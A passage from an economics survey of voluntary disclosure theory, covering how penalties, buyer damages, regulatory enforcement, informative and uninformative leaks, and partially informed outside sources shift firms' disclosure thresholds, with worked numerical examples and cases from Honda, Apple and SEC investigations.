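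b = p·F(t)·g_I / [p·F(t)·g_I + (1 − p)·g_U].

The penalty K(b) is zero when b is zero and rises with b. An uninformed manager can suffer it too, because investors only suspect concealment. With no disclosure cost, the threshold becomes

t = P0(t) − [g_I/(1 − g_I)]·K(b).

The disclosure threshold is lower with a penalty than without one. Managers with values between the two thresholds disclose even though silence would give them a higher expected price, because they fear an analyst's report. Frenkel and colleagues call this precautionary disclosure, and predict that large firms will do more of it if they are more exposed to lawsuits.

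They also find that no penalty of this kind, however severe, can bring about full disclosure. If nearly all informed managers disclose, a manager whose bad news comes out through an analyst was probably uninformed. Both b and the penalty are then close to zero, so a manager with the worst possible news can safely stay silent.

The argument requires g_U to be above zero, although Frenkel and colleagues state the result without that condition. If g_U is zero, the third party can learn v only when the sender has it. If the third party reports v and the sender hasn't disclosed it, the sender must have concealed it, so b equals one and the penalty stays at its full size even if almost everyone discloses. Full disclosure is then possible if g_I·K(1) is at least (1 − g_I) times the gap between μ and the lowest value. The table compares the two cases in the running example, with g_I = 0.5 and a penalty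 proportional to b.

| Penalty when concealment is certain, K(1) | Threshold if g_U = 0.5 | Threshold if g_U = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 0.366 |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.272 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| 0.5 | 0.151 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0 |

The exception covers information that only the firm could have produced, such as the results of its own clinical trials. Disclosure also changes gradually near the exception. If g_U is 0.01 and K(1) is 1, the threshold is about 0.005, so informed firms withhold only the worst half a percent of values.

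In the table, adding an outsider who sometimes finds what firms have missed lowers the threshold from 0.366 to 0.309 when there is no penalty, but raises it from 0 to 0.151 when K(1) is 0.5. With such an outsider, firms caught out by a report can plausibly claim that they didn't know, so they have less reason to fear a report. The price after silence depends on m, which compares how often the third party stays silent when the firm is informed and when it is not, whereas the penalty depends on g_I/g_U, which compares how often the third party reports in those cases.

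Frenkel and colleagues conclude that coverage has an ambiguous effect on precautionary disclosure, because more coverage makes a report more likely but may also make it weaker evidence of concealment. In their model of independent discovery, where manager and analyst may each notice the same event, g_I/g_U does not change with coverage, so precautionary disclosure increases with coverage. Even then, the overall effect on disclosure is unclear, because coverage also raises m, which encourages silence.

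The order of moves matters only when exposure carries a penalty. If managers know when an analyst is about to publish, they can disclose just beforehand and avoid the penalty. The threat then has no effect on managers whose news the analyst has missed, and disclosure follows the same pattern as without a penalty. Managers therefore disclose as a precaution only when they don't know what analysts have found.

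### Damages that buyers can claim

Courts may order a seller to pay the buyer damages instead of a fine. In the United States, Rule 10b-5 bars misleading omissions in connection with the sale of securities, and investors who bought shares while a firm hid important information can sue under it for part of what they overpaid. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) shows that larger damages, or a better chance of winning them, can make sellers less forthcoming.

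A seller learns v with probability p, as in Dye's 1985 model, and sells an asset to competing buyers. If the seller has withheld v, a "fact finder", such as an auditor or a reporter, discovers this after the sale with probability g. The seller must then pay the buyer

β·(P0 − v),

where P0 − v is the overpayment and β is the damages multiplier. Discovery comes too late to change the sale price, so a seller that withholds v expects to end up with P0 − gβ·(P0 − v). This exceeds v by

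(1 − gβ)·(P0 − v).

As long as gβ is below one, the seller gains from silence whenever v is below P0, just as it would without damages. It expects to repay only a fraction gβ of the overpayment, so damages reduce the profit from concealment but never turn it into a loss.

With damages, someone who buys from a silent seller gets both the asset and a possible claim for compensation, so competition between buyers raises P0 by the expected value of that claim. An informed seller discloses only values above P0, so a higher P0 leads it to withhold more. A higher g or β makes the claim more valuable and therefore reduces disclosure.

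Adding the value of the claim to the price formula gives the equilibrium condition

(1 − p)(μ − t) = (1 − gβ)·p·∫F(v)dv,

where the integral again runs from the lowest value up to t. The only change from the standard model is the factor 1 − gβ. Leaks that reveal a fraction gβ of what informed firms know, and nothing else, produce exactly the same condition. Buyers are willing to pay the same for an unknown asset whether someone removes half of the concealed bad ones before the sale or refunds half of the overpayment afterwards. In the uniform example with p = 0.8 and gβ = 0.5, the threshold is therefore 0.366, as it is when half of the information leaks.

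Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, a working version of the article, solves the model for a normal distribution. Write the threshold as t = μ + σx, where σ is the standard deviation of v, and let α = 1 − gβ. Then x is the only solution of

x·(1 − p + αp·Φ(x)) + αp·φ(x) = 0,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An informed seller withholds with probability Φ(x). With p = 0.8, the solutions are as follows.

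| Expected share of the overpayment repaid (gβ) | x | Informed sellers who withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.64 | 26% |
| 0.25 | −0.55 | 29% |
| 0.50 | −0.44 | 33% |
| 0.75 | −0.28 | 39% |
| 0.90 | −0.13 | 45% |

Since x is always negative, at least half of informed sellers disclose, however large or small the damages are. The mean and variance of v drop out of the equation, as they do in the standard model.

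On average, damages cost the seller nothing, because buyers pay for the expected compensation in advance. Dye calls them a "net wash". But they redistribute money between sellers. Uninformed sellers collect the higher price and never pay damages, while informed sellers with very bad news can end up worse off than without the law.

Damages may be useful even when they reduce disclosure. In one version of Dye's model, the seller can invest in the asset before the sale, as a car owner does by maintaining the car. Without damages, every seller that withholds gets the same price, so a seller gains nothing from small improvements to a bad asset. Damages give the seller a reason to invest, because it pays less for a better asset if the fact finder discovers the truth. In the example with p = 0.8, raising gβ from 0 to 0.5 increases investment by about 13%, even though more sellers withhold.

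Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, found that less disclosure always went with less investment. In that model, the firm's current shareholders pay the damages after discovery, while the firm aims to maximise its earlier share price. The contrast suggests that who bears the damages affects investment as well as disclosure.

The 2013 model is closer to securities law in other ways. A firm is liable only if the withheld information was material, meaning important enough to affect the price noticeably, and it pays legal costs as well as damages. Dye found that the effect of raising the materiality threshold depends on its current level. If the threshold is low, raising it leads firms to hide more because they can do so without risk. If it is already high, investors become so suspicious of silence that raising it further leads firms to disclose more. Better detection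 increases withholding in only some cases in this model.

### How far the damages result goes

The result depends heavily on gβ being below one. Dye notes that when gβ is above one, the formula implies that sellers disclose bad news and withhold good news. This happens only because the formula makes damages negative when the asset is worth more than its price, as though the buyer had to compensate the seller. If damages can't fall below zero, every informed seller discloses once gβ exceeds one. Withholding therefore rises towards 50% as gβ approaches one and falls to zero when gβ exceeds one.

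Courts rarely come near that point. Dye observes that investors in securities cases usually recover much less than they lost, and many cases of concealment are never discovered. If the court makes the seller repay the overpayment and also pay damages of β times that amount, the seller is not deterred when g(1 + β) < 1, where g is the chance of discovery. Even full repayment plus damages of the same amount would not deter a seller who faced a 40% chance of discovery.

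A cost that the buyer doesn't receive weakens the result much sooner. Suppose discovery also costs the seller a fixed K, such as legal fees or harm to its career. The threshold becomes

t = P0(t) − gK/(1 − gβ).

In the uniform example with g = 0.5 and β = 1, a K of 0.059 cancels the entire effect of damages on disclosure. The figure is the same for leaks because the two problems are again identical. Executives who lose their jobs after a scandal may easily suffer more than that, so I don't expect larger damages to reduce disclosure where managers have much to lose personally.

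There is also some evidence against the prediction of Dye's model. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues compared firms affected by three legal changes with similar unaffected firms. Managers issued fewer earnings forecasts when they expected a lower risk of lawsuits and more when they expected a higher one, and the change was mainly in forecasts of bad news. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of damages, since the threat of a lawsuit also includes legal fees and personal costs.

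In *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) question another assumption. Most of these models, including Dye's, assume "delayed omniscience", meaning that the court eventually learns exactly what the seller knew. Real courts may see only that the price fell further than expected. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski model litigation over time with damages based on the unexpected part of the fall, and find a range of awards within which higher damages increase disclosure.

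Liability can also help by keeping bad projects off the market. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski describe a model by Choi and Spier in which firms with unproductive projects can raise money by hiding what they know. Stronger liability deters more of these firms from raising funds. In Dye's basic model the seller always sells, so damages can't have this benefit.

### Who receives the money

A fine paid to the state gives buyers no claim, so it doesn't raise P0 in the same way. The size of the payment also matters. The table shows the threshold for four kinds of penalty in the uniform example, with p = 0.8 and a 50% chance that someone discovers the concealment after the sale. Without any penalty, the threshold is 0.309.

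| Size of the penalty | Paid to the buyer | Paid to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the overpayment | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.261 |

A fine equal to the overpayment has no effect on disclosure if the state keeps it. The seller still compares v with P0, and buyers have no reason to pay more because they do not receive the fine. The fixed fine increases disclosure even though it is smaller on average. Sellers who withhold in the standard model are overpaid by about 0.155 on average, but those near the threshold are overpaid by almost nothing, so a fine equal to the overpayment barely affects them, while a fixed fine makes them disclose. Paying the fixed fine to buyers increases disclosure by less, because it raises P0 a little.

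Honda's penalty for failing to report accidents to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was close to the fixed fine paid to the state. According to Nawaguna (2015), in *Honda will pay 70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*, Honda left out 1,729 cases of death or injury between July 2003 and June 2014, eight of which involved ruptured Takata air bags. An outside audit ordered by the regulator uncovered the omissions, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015).

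The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced two civil penalties of $35 million each against Honda, one for unreported deaths and injuries and one for unreported warranty claims. Congress had capped a single fine at $35 million (WVPE, *Honda fined 70 million underreporting deaths and injuries*), so the agency fined the company twice. The first penalty was about $20,000 per unreported case.

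Honda's agreement with NHTSA required it to pay the fine to the United States, so the prospect of such a fine gave buyers no reason to pay more for a Honda that might have undisclosed defects. A cap on fines also limits deterrence when the stakes are highest, because a fine at the cap can't rise with the harm or with the profit from concealment. However, Honda blamed faulty databases and a misreading of which documents it had to report, so the case is not a clean example of strategic silence.

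### Enforcement

Regulators can also look harder for the worst cases. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) studies a rule that requires informed firms to disclose any value v below a legal limit, A. The probability of detecting a firm that breaks the rule is q·(A − v)/A, where q measures how intensively the authorities investigate, so detection becomes more likely as v falls. A firm they catch must publish v and pay the authorities ρ times the overpayment.

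A firm that breaks the rule gains only if its probability of detection is below 1/(1 + ρ). This is the clawback condition from Dye's model, but now it fails for the firms with the worst news. All informed firms below

A·[1 − 1/((1 + ρ)q)]

obey the rule. For example, if A = 0.25, q = 0.8 and ρ = 1, firms worth less than about 0.094 disclose and those between 0.094 and 0.25 break the law. Firms somewhat above the limit also say nothing, which is legal, and firms with good news disclose voluntarily. A flat fine with a constant chance of detection works the other way round, by bringing forward the firms with the mildest bad news.

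Stronger enforcement leads more low-value firms to obey the rule. This raises the average value of the firms that stay silent, and therefore P0, so some firms with good news no longer find it worthwhile to disclose. Franke and Simons find that enforcement crowds out voluntary disclosure even though buyers receive no damages. Average mispricing still falls, because the market learns about the firms it would have overvalued most.

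These models assume that the firm has the information with some fixed probability. But a firm that expects punishment for hiding bad results may decide not to look for them. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model this choice for a firm that can test whether its product is safe. The public can't observe whether the firm ran the test. If the firm reports nothing, an agency runs its own inspection, which finds an unsafe product with probability g and also uncovers any test result the firm has hidden. The firm then pays a fine, K.

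A company with a bad result compares the fine with the profit it can make if nobody finds out. Let π be that profit, which depends on how safe the public believes the product to be. The company reports honestly if

K ≥ [(1 − g)/g]·π.

Better detection makes hiding riskier, but it also raises π. The agency looks only for bad news, so when a thorough search finds none, the public becomes more confident in the product, and a company that has escaped detection earns more. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect.

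The confidence effect can be strong enough that better detection requires a larger fine. In one of Dahm and colleagues' examples, the product is safe with probability 0.2 and profit is the cube of the public's belief that it is safe, so a product known to be safe earns 1. If the public expects honest reporting, the smallest fine that ensures it is 0.037 with a weaker agency (g = 0.5) and 0.043 with a stronger one (g = 0.8). Larger fines never make the company hide more in this model, unlike larger damages in Dye's.

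Enforcement also makes the test less attractive. Without enforcement, a company can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so a test can only help it. If it must publish the result either way, a bad result loses it sales that it would have made without the test. In the same example, if the test is informative with probability 0.2, the most the company would pay for it falls by about 11% when an agency with g = 0.5 enforces honest reporting, and by about 31% when g = 0.8. If profit were proportional to the public's belief, the company would pay nothing for a test that it had to report honestly, because the possible gain and loss would cancel out.

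Fines for hiding test results can make a company report more honestly, but they can also lead it to stop testing, and this loss of information has to be weighed against the gain in honesty. Dahm and colleagues model a market with two consumers and measure welfare as profits plus consumers' benefits, minus side effects and the cost of inspections. Welfare is 480 without enforcement. A fine of 990 with a 34% chance of detection raises it to 505, because the company still tests its product and now reports the result. With a fine of 300 and a 63% chance of detection, the public trusts untested products enough that the company stops testing, and welfare drops to 451.

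When a second market is added under the same enforcement policy, the policy that worked best in the first market leaves the company in the second free to hide bad results, and total welfare is 1,227. A slightly stricter policy, with a fine of 1,000 and a 36% chance of detection, ends the hiding but also leads the second company to stop testing, and total welfare falls to 933.

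## Leaks that show something was withheld but not what

An outsider can reveal that a firm is withholding news without knowing the news itself. If investors hear that a drug company has finished a trial, they learn that it is withholding the result, but not what the result is. An executive's share sales can give a similar hint if a broker tells other clients about them. In the earlier models, a third party that published anything published v itself. When investors learn only that the sender is informed, they have to guess v, knowing that the sender preferred to stay silent.

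*Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure* (Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, 2022) adds both kinds of leak to Dye's 1985 model. A leak can occur only if the sender is informed, so g_U is zero and g_I is the probability of a leak when an informed sender stays silent. With probability ψ the leak is complete and reveals v. Otherwise it is uninformative and shows that the sender is withholding something but not what. The sender decides whether to disclose before knowing whether a leak will occur or which kind it will be. Ebert and colleagues treat leaks as accidents because, in most of the studies they cite, leaks result from carelessness or come from third parties, such as suppliers and lenders who break confidentiality clauses.

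### The sender at the threshold

Let L stand for E(v | v < t), the average of the withheld values. Investors who see an uninformative leak know only that v is below t, so they pay L. A silent sender therefore expects

g_I·[ψ·v + (1 − ψ)·L] + (1 − g_I)·P0.

A sender exactly at the threshold gets the same from speaking as from silence. Setting v = t and rearranging gives the equilibrium condition

t = P0(t) − [g_I/(1 − g_I)]·(1 − ψ)·(t − L).

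This condition has the same form as the one for a fine on exposed senders, with (1 − ψ)(t − L) in place of K. Here investors impose the penalty by treating the sender at the threshold like all the senders with worse news. A complete leak imposes no such penalty, because that sender then receives a price of t, the same as under disclosure.

In the running example, v is uniform on [0,1] and p = 0.8. If half of all secrets leak and every leak is uninformative, the threshold is 0.25. A firm worth 0.25 receives 0.375 if nothing leaks and 0.125 if something does, for an average of 0.25. If every leak were complete instead, the threshold would be 0.366.

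Firms with very bad news, by contrast, prefer an uninformative leak to a complete one. A firm worth 0.05 would be valued at 0.125 after an uninformative leak and only 0.05 after a complete one. But these firms stay silent in either case, so their preference doesn't affect the threshold. Only firms with moderately bad news change their behaviour, because they lose when investors mistake their news for something worse. Ebert and colleagues therefore find that a higher ψ, which means investors better understand what leaks out, always reduces disclosure.

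### Likelier leaks

An increase in g_I has two opposed effects. Investors catch withholding senders more often, which Ebert and colleagues call the revelation effect. But when nothing leaks, investors become more confident that there was nothing to leak, so P0 rises, which benefits senders who withheld without being caught. This is the concealment effect, and it is the only one that occurs when all leaks are complete, the case that the silence ratio already covers.

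We can tell which effect is larger because investors pay the right price on average, so any gain to uninformed senders must come from informed ones. At a given threshold, a higher chance of a leak raises P0, which benefits every uninformed sender. The informed senders who withhold must therefore lose the same amount in total, whatever the value of ψ.

ψ determines how the withholding senders share the loss. If ψ = 0, they all expect the same payoff from silence, so they all lose. The sender at the threshold now prefers to disclose, so more likely leaks always increase disclosure. If ψ = 1, the loss falls on the senders with the worst news. The sender at the threshold risks nothing and benefits from the higher P0, so more likely leaks always reduce disclosure.

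Ebert and colleagues prove that between these extremes the threshold either falls as g_I grows or rises to a single peak and then falls. In their example, with ψ = 0.9, it peaks at about 0.36 when the leak probability is 0.72. The table shows this case alongside the two extremes.

| Probability of a leak (g_I) | Threshold if ψ = 0 | Threshold if ψ = 0.9 | Threshold if ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
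| 0.25 | 0.287 | 0.328 | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.349 | 0.366 |
| 0.72 | 0.188 | 0.362 | 0.407 |
| 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.318 | 0.458 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.495 |

The last row shows that a small share of uninformative leaks removes most of the crowding out that complete leaks cause. If one leak in ten is uninformative, firms facing a 99% chance of a leak withhold only the worst 8% of values instead of nearly all below-average news. These firms gain so little from silence that even a small risk of looking worse than they are leads most of them to disclose.

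Ebert and colleagues summarise their result by saying that likelier leaks reduce disclosure when leaks are rare. That needs a qualification, which follows from their own equations. Let w be the probability that a silent sender is uninformed, given that nothing has leaked. Differentiating the equilibrium condition shows that likelier leaks reduce disclosure exactly when

ψ·(1 − g_I)/(1 − ψ·g_I) > w.

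When leaks are very rare, this simplifies to ψ > w. In the running example without leaks, 45% of silent firms are uninformed, so if fewer than 45% of leaks are complete, even the rarest leaks increase disclosure and the threshold has no rising part. For p = 0.2, the cutoff is 89%. So when investors doubt that firms know much, leaks discourage disclosure only if a very large share of them are complete.

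The left side of the inequality falls to zero as leaks become certain. So as long as some leaks are uninformative, enough leaking always pushes firms back towards disclosure. With ψ = 0.9, firms disclose more than they would without leaks once g_I exceeds about 0.91.

Ebert and colleagues therefore predict that a higher chance of leaks will increase disclosure in industries with complex products and business models, where outsiders struggle to work out what leaked information is worth, and reduce it where the implications are clear. This prediction is hard to test as it stands, because complex firms also differ from simpler ones in how much investors think their managers know and in how much disclosure costs them.

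### Leaks that are merely blurred

Most real leaks reveal some of the withheld information but not all of it. Ebert and colleagues check their results in a version of the model where a leak gives investors a noisy signal of the true value v, spread evenly between v − ε and v + ε. Unless the noise is very large, a sender whose value is at the disclosure threshold t then expects a price of t − ε/2 after a leak.

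The shortfall arises because investors know that a silent sender's value can't exceed t. They discount a signal that is above the true value, but have no reason to correct one that is below it. A blurred leak can therefore hurt a sender at the threshold but can't help it. With ε = 0.1 and g_I = 0.5, the threshold in the running example is 0.317, compared with 0.366 for exact leaks. There is also still a single peak, which moves to a higher leak probability as the signal gets sharper.

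All of this assumes that investors recognise a leak as genuine. In the 2024 model by Frenkel and colleagues, investors can't tell real news from fake, so a report no longer proves that the manager knows anything, and outside news reduces disclosure.

### Why the minimum principle fails

In Dye's model, the equilibrium threshold is the one that minimizes P0. This is still true when leaks are complete, but not when they are uninformative.

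This follows from the equilibrium condition. The penalty term is positive whenever uninformative leaks are possible, so t is below P0(t). The curve P0(t) is still falling there, so the equilibrium lies to the left of the curve's lowest point. In the example with ψ = 0 and g_I = 0.5, the lowest possible P0 is 0.366, and the equilibrium price is 0.375.

If a firm worth 0.3 stays silent and nothing leaks, investors will overpay for it by 0.075. The firm still discloses, because a leak would lower its price to 0.125, which brings its expected price from staying silent down to 0.25. The risk of a leak pushes firms to disclose, as does investors' suspicion of silence, so the price of a silent firm that no leak has exposed can be higher than the principle allows even though firms disclose more.

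A leak can also improve prices without revealing any firm's value. In the running example with g_I = 0.5, uninformative leaks reduce the expected squared pricing error from 0.0318 to 0.0271, which is about 94% of the improvement from complete leaks. They separate silent firms that are certainly hiding something from those that may not be, and they prompt firms worth between 0.25 and 0.309 to disclose.

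### Leaks that cost the firm money

Disclosure may help competitors, and so may a leak. Ebert and colleagues extend the model so that disclosure and a complete leak both cost the firm c, while an uninformative leak costs δ·c, with δ between zero and one. A rival that learns only that a product exists can still start preparing for it, though less precisely than one with the specifications. The effective cost of disclosure becomes

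C = c·[1 − g_I·(1 − ψ)·δ/(1 − ψ·g_I)].

If all leaks are complete, C equals c, which matches the earlier result that a firm can't free-ride on a newspaper when publication does the damage regardless of who publishes. Uninformative leaks make C smaller, because the firm may suffer part of the harm even if it keeps quiet. With c = 0.1, the threshold in the running example is 0.418 without a third party. If half of all secrets leak and the leaks are uninformative, the threshold falls to 0.377 when the leaks do no competitive harm and to 0.312 when they do as much harm as disclosure. The earlier conclusions about ψ and g_I still hold with these costs.

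### A chance to respond

So far, a firm exposed as withholding information has had to accept whatever investors would pay. In practice, the firm can respond to a leak, and being able to respond changes what it does beforehand.

Ebert and colleagues let the sender speak again after the first price has formed. Once a leak has shown that the sender is informed but not what it knows, the original unravelling argument applies, so every exposed sender discloses and the price recovers to v. If nothing has leaked, a silent sender has no reason to change its mind.

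Let λ be the weight that the sender puts on the first price, and 1 − λ the weight on the price after a possible response. An uninformative leak now harms the sender at the threshold only through the first price, so the condition becomes

t = P0(t) − [g_I/(1 − g_I)]·λ·(1 − ψ)·(t − L).

A longer time horizon thus has the same effect as more complete leaks. With ψ = 0 and g_I = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 for a sender who cares only about the first price, 0.295 for one who weighs both prices equally, and close to 0.366 for one who cares almost entirely about the later price. If the sender gives the first price less than about 38% of the weight, these leaks lead to less disclosure than no leaks.

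Managers who worry about the near-term share price therefore disclose more, which reverses the usual complaint about short-termism. But the result depends on a narrow meaning of "long-term". The later price in this model is the price after the manager has had one more chance to speak, and if nothing has leaked, a manager who withheld information still has an inflated price then. A manager who cared about the price after the truth had come out anyway, say in the annual accounts, would have little to gain from hiding it. The model is better read as comparing managers who can answer a leak before it costs them anything with managers who can't, perhaps because they are about to sell shares.

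With competitive costs, patience reduces early disclosure in another way. Ebert and colleagues assume that late disclosures come too late for rivals to exploit. Some patient senders therefore avoid the cost by staying silent at first and publishing later, even though nothing has leaked.

Ebert and colleagues give Apple's iPhone 12 as an example of a firm answering a leak. Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs 5G iPhone Delay, Nikkei Says; Shares Fall* (2020) describes a March 2020 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Apple was discussing a delay of "months". Apple declined to comment. Fortune (2020) reported that on 30 July Apple's finance chief told analysts the new phones would probably be "a few weeks" late. In the model's terms, investors feared the worst after a vague leak, and the company then published the milder truth.

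The details fit less well. Ebert and colleagues describe considerable falls in the share price during the months of rumours, but the fall after Nikkei's report was about 0.6%. One of Nikkei's sources thought Apple might not yet know its own timetable, in which case the report did not prove that Apple was withholding one. The shares rose 6% after hours on 30 July, but Apple had just announced revenue of $59.7 billion when analysts expected $52.6 billion, so it is hard to tell from the rise how investors took the news of the delay.

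Their other Apple example is a 2017 video of an iPhone X that an engineer's daughter filmed on the company's campus. Apple had already unveiled the phone, as Chris Smith (2017) pointed out in *Apple engineer fired after sharing his iPhone X with the world*, though Ebert and colleagues describe it as unannounced. The video did apparently show code names of unreleased products in a notes app. That is close to a pure uninformative leak, since a code name reveals that a project exists but almost nothing about its value.

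### When investors may already know

The same logic applies if investors find out before the firm decides whether to disclose. *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?* (Ebert and Schneider, 2017) studies a firm that doesn't know what the market knows. In one version, investors may have learned that the manager is informed. In the other, they may have learned v as well. The first version corresponds to ψ = 0 and the second to ψ = 1. Their results point in opposite directions, each matching the corresponding case.

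In their numerical example, v is uniform between 1 and 2 and the manager is informed 70% of the time. The threshold is 1.354 if investors know nothing, 1.275 if there is a 50% chance that they know only that the manager is informed, and 1.405 if there is a 50% chance that they also know v. Knowing only that the manager is informed always lowers the threshold from 1.354, and also knowing v always raises it, so the ranking holds even if investors are much more likely to have one kind of knowledge than the other.

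Firms with moderately bad news feel pressure to disclose because they must decide before they know whether investors have learned that they are informed. If an informed manager could see what investors knew before deciding, the manager would disclose everything when investors knew the manager was informed, and would otherwise use the higher threshold that applies to complete leaks.

Ebert and Schneider built on *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye, 1998), in which each investor may learn that the firm has information. Investors bid for the firm in a sealed-bid auction, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. Dye found that the disclosure threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to be informed, just as it does with uninformative leaks.

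The expected sale price first falls and then rises as the probability that an investor is informed increases, even though investors are risk-neutral. Dye attributes this to the winner's curse. Bidders who don't know whether the firm is hiding something are most likely to win when better-informed rivals have bid low, so they bid cautiously. This problem disappears when no investors are informed or all of them are, which would explain why the price is lowest at intermediate probabilities. In the other models in this section, the whole market sees the same leak, so the expected price stays at the prior mean.

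US securities enforcement offers a real example of a signal that only some investors notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission keeps its formal investigations confidential, but when it refuses a freedom-of-information request on the ground that enforcement proceedings are under way, the refusal suggests that an investigation exists without revealing what it has found. *Does the Freedom of Information Act Foil the Securities and Exchange Commission’s...* reports that such refusals predict a substantial number of current and future investigations, and that the firms' shares do significantly worse afterwards.

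According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020), 19% of firms under investigation disclose it at the outset, and 44% have disclosed it by the end. The median firm's shares trail the market by 5.7% after one year and 9.4% after two. This slow decline suggests that most investors miss the hint when it appears, whereas the leak model assumes that they all notice it and the price falls at once. A manager who expects few investors to notice has little reason to disclose early.

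## Outside sources that know only part of the truth

A laboratory that tests a company's drug collects separate evidence, which may be wrong, on the same question as the company's own trial, but does not learn what that trial found. A rival's results or an economist's forecast can also provide some information about a firm's value without fully revealing it, so a silent firm cannot be sure how the outside information will affect its price.

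Kartik and colleagues study this problem with several senders. In terms of the drug example, the drug is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Each sender is informed with some probability and has its own evidence. The senders' errors are unrelated, so one sender's evidence helps predict another's only by indicating whether the drug works. Here v is a sender's own estimate of the probability that the drug works, and the price is the investors' estimate. Some senders want a high price and others, such as competitors, may want a low one.

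A sender incurs a cost c if it discloses or a cost K if it conceals. Unlike the fines in earlier sections, K falls on every informed sender that stays silent, whether or not anyone finds out. If both costs are zero, adding another source does not change the disclosure threshold, which is the irrelevance result described earlier. Adding a source reduces disclosure when disclosing is costly and increases it when concealing is costly.

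### Why a sender expects others to come round

All three results follow from a theorem the same economists published in 2021, called "information validates the prior". If two people disagree, each expects new evidence to move the other, on average, towards their own view. They expect a larger movement when the evidence is more informative.

Suppose a company believes that its drug works with probability 0.4, while investors, who have heard nothing from the company, put the probability at 0.3. A laboratory then runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a good result raises the investors' estimate to 0.632 and a bad one lowers it to 0.097. Investors expect a good result 38% of the time, so they expect their estimate to stay at 0.3 on average. The company expects a good result 44% of the time, so it expects the investors' estimate to rise to 0.332 on average. The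 company would expect the estimate to rise to 0.360 if the test were right 90% of the time, and to 0.4 if it were always right.

With only two states, the proof is short. Let A be the average price after the outside evidence if the drug works, and B the average price if it fails. The company expects v·A + (1 − v)·B. Investors expect P0·A + (1 − P0)·B, which must equal P0, because nobody can expect evidence to change their own estimate in a particular direction. Subtracting one from the other shows that a silent company expects a price of

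P0 + h·(v − P0), where h = A − B.

The number h is 0 for a useless source, 1 for a source that settles the question, and about 0.32 in the example with the 80% test.

A company with a disclosure cost discloses if v − c is at least this expected price. Rearranging gives the threshold

t = P0(t) + c/(1 − h),

and with a concealment cost the threshold is

t = P0(t) − K/(1 − h).

When there is neither cost, t equals P0(t) and h drops out of the equation. The disclosure cost formula has the same form as the one for a third party that reveals v exactly, except that h replaces the probability of revelation.

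Whether the prospect of outside evidence makes silence more or less attractive depends on whether the company or investors are more optimistic at the disclosure threshold. A company that must pay to disclose stays silent even when its own estimate is somewhat higher than investors'. It expects outside evidence to raise the price, so waiting becomes more attractive. A company that pays for concealment stays silent only when investors are more optimistic than it is, so it expects the evidence to lower the price.

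The running example fits this model if v is uniform on [0,1] and p = 0.8. The table gives the thresholds for costs of 0.1.

| Other source | Disclosure cost of 0.1 | No cost | Concealment cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.418 | 0.309 | 0.218 |
| A second sender just like the first | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.196 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 0.478 | 0.309 | 0.179 |
| A test that is right 90% of the time | 0.634 | 0.309 | 0.103 |

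The second sender has less effect than the tests because it is sometimes uninformed and withholds its own bad news. When concealment is costly and one sender discloses more, its messages become more informative, which leads the other to disclose more too. When disclosure is costly, the other sender instead responds by disclosing less.

The result for costly disclosure resembles free-riding, but Kartik and colleagues point out that it also holds when the other sender wants the opposite outcome. A drug company does not expect a competitor to advertise its product, but it may expect the competitor's evidence, or failure to produce any, to bring investors closer to its own view. The results also hold if investors don't know which way a sender is biased.

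The irrelevance result holds for any sender that always prefers a higher price, but the other two results depend on the sender caring only about the average price. They can reverse if the sender is very averse to risk. For example, suppose the sender's payoff is −1/b², where b is the investors' final estimate, so that very low estimates are disastrous. When disclosure is costly, silence leaves this sender with a low estimate that bad outside evidence could push close to zero, so a better outside source makes the sender disclose more. A manager who would lose their job if the share price collapsed might behave this way.

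### Do people reason like this?

The theorem concerns what people expect others to believe, which researchers can test in a laboratory. In *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025), participants who shared a starting belief with someone else did not expect new evidence to move that person's belief in a particular direction. When the starting beliefs differed, participants expected evidence to bring the other person's belief closer to their own. Both findings agree with the theory.

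However, the expected movement depended less on the quality of the evidence than the theorem predicts. Detkova, whose doctoral thesis includes the experiment, attributes this partly to participants changing their own beliefs too little and partly to their recognising that others do the same. Managers who reason this way would still respond to outside sources in the predicted direction, but the gap between the last two rows of the table would probably be smaller. The experiment tests the theorem but not disclosure itself, where managers must also work out what investors infer from silence.

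### Senders who share the same evidence

The irrelevance result fails when senders share the same evidence. Suppose two firms may each learn the size of an oil field they own jointly, and disclosure is free. If both want a high price, Kartik and colleagues show that they behave like a single sender that is informed whenever either of them is. With p = 0.8 for each firm, at least one is informed with probability 0.96. Silence from both is therefore more suspicious than silence from a single firm would be, and the threshold in the running example falls from 0.309 to 0.167.

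If one firm wants a high price and the other a low one, each discloses less than it would alone. Investors know the second firm would have published bad news if it had any, so its silence makes the first firm's silence look better. In the running example, the first firm publishes only values above 0.5 and the second only values below 0.5.

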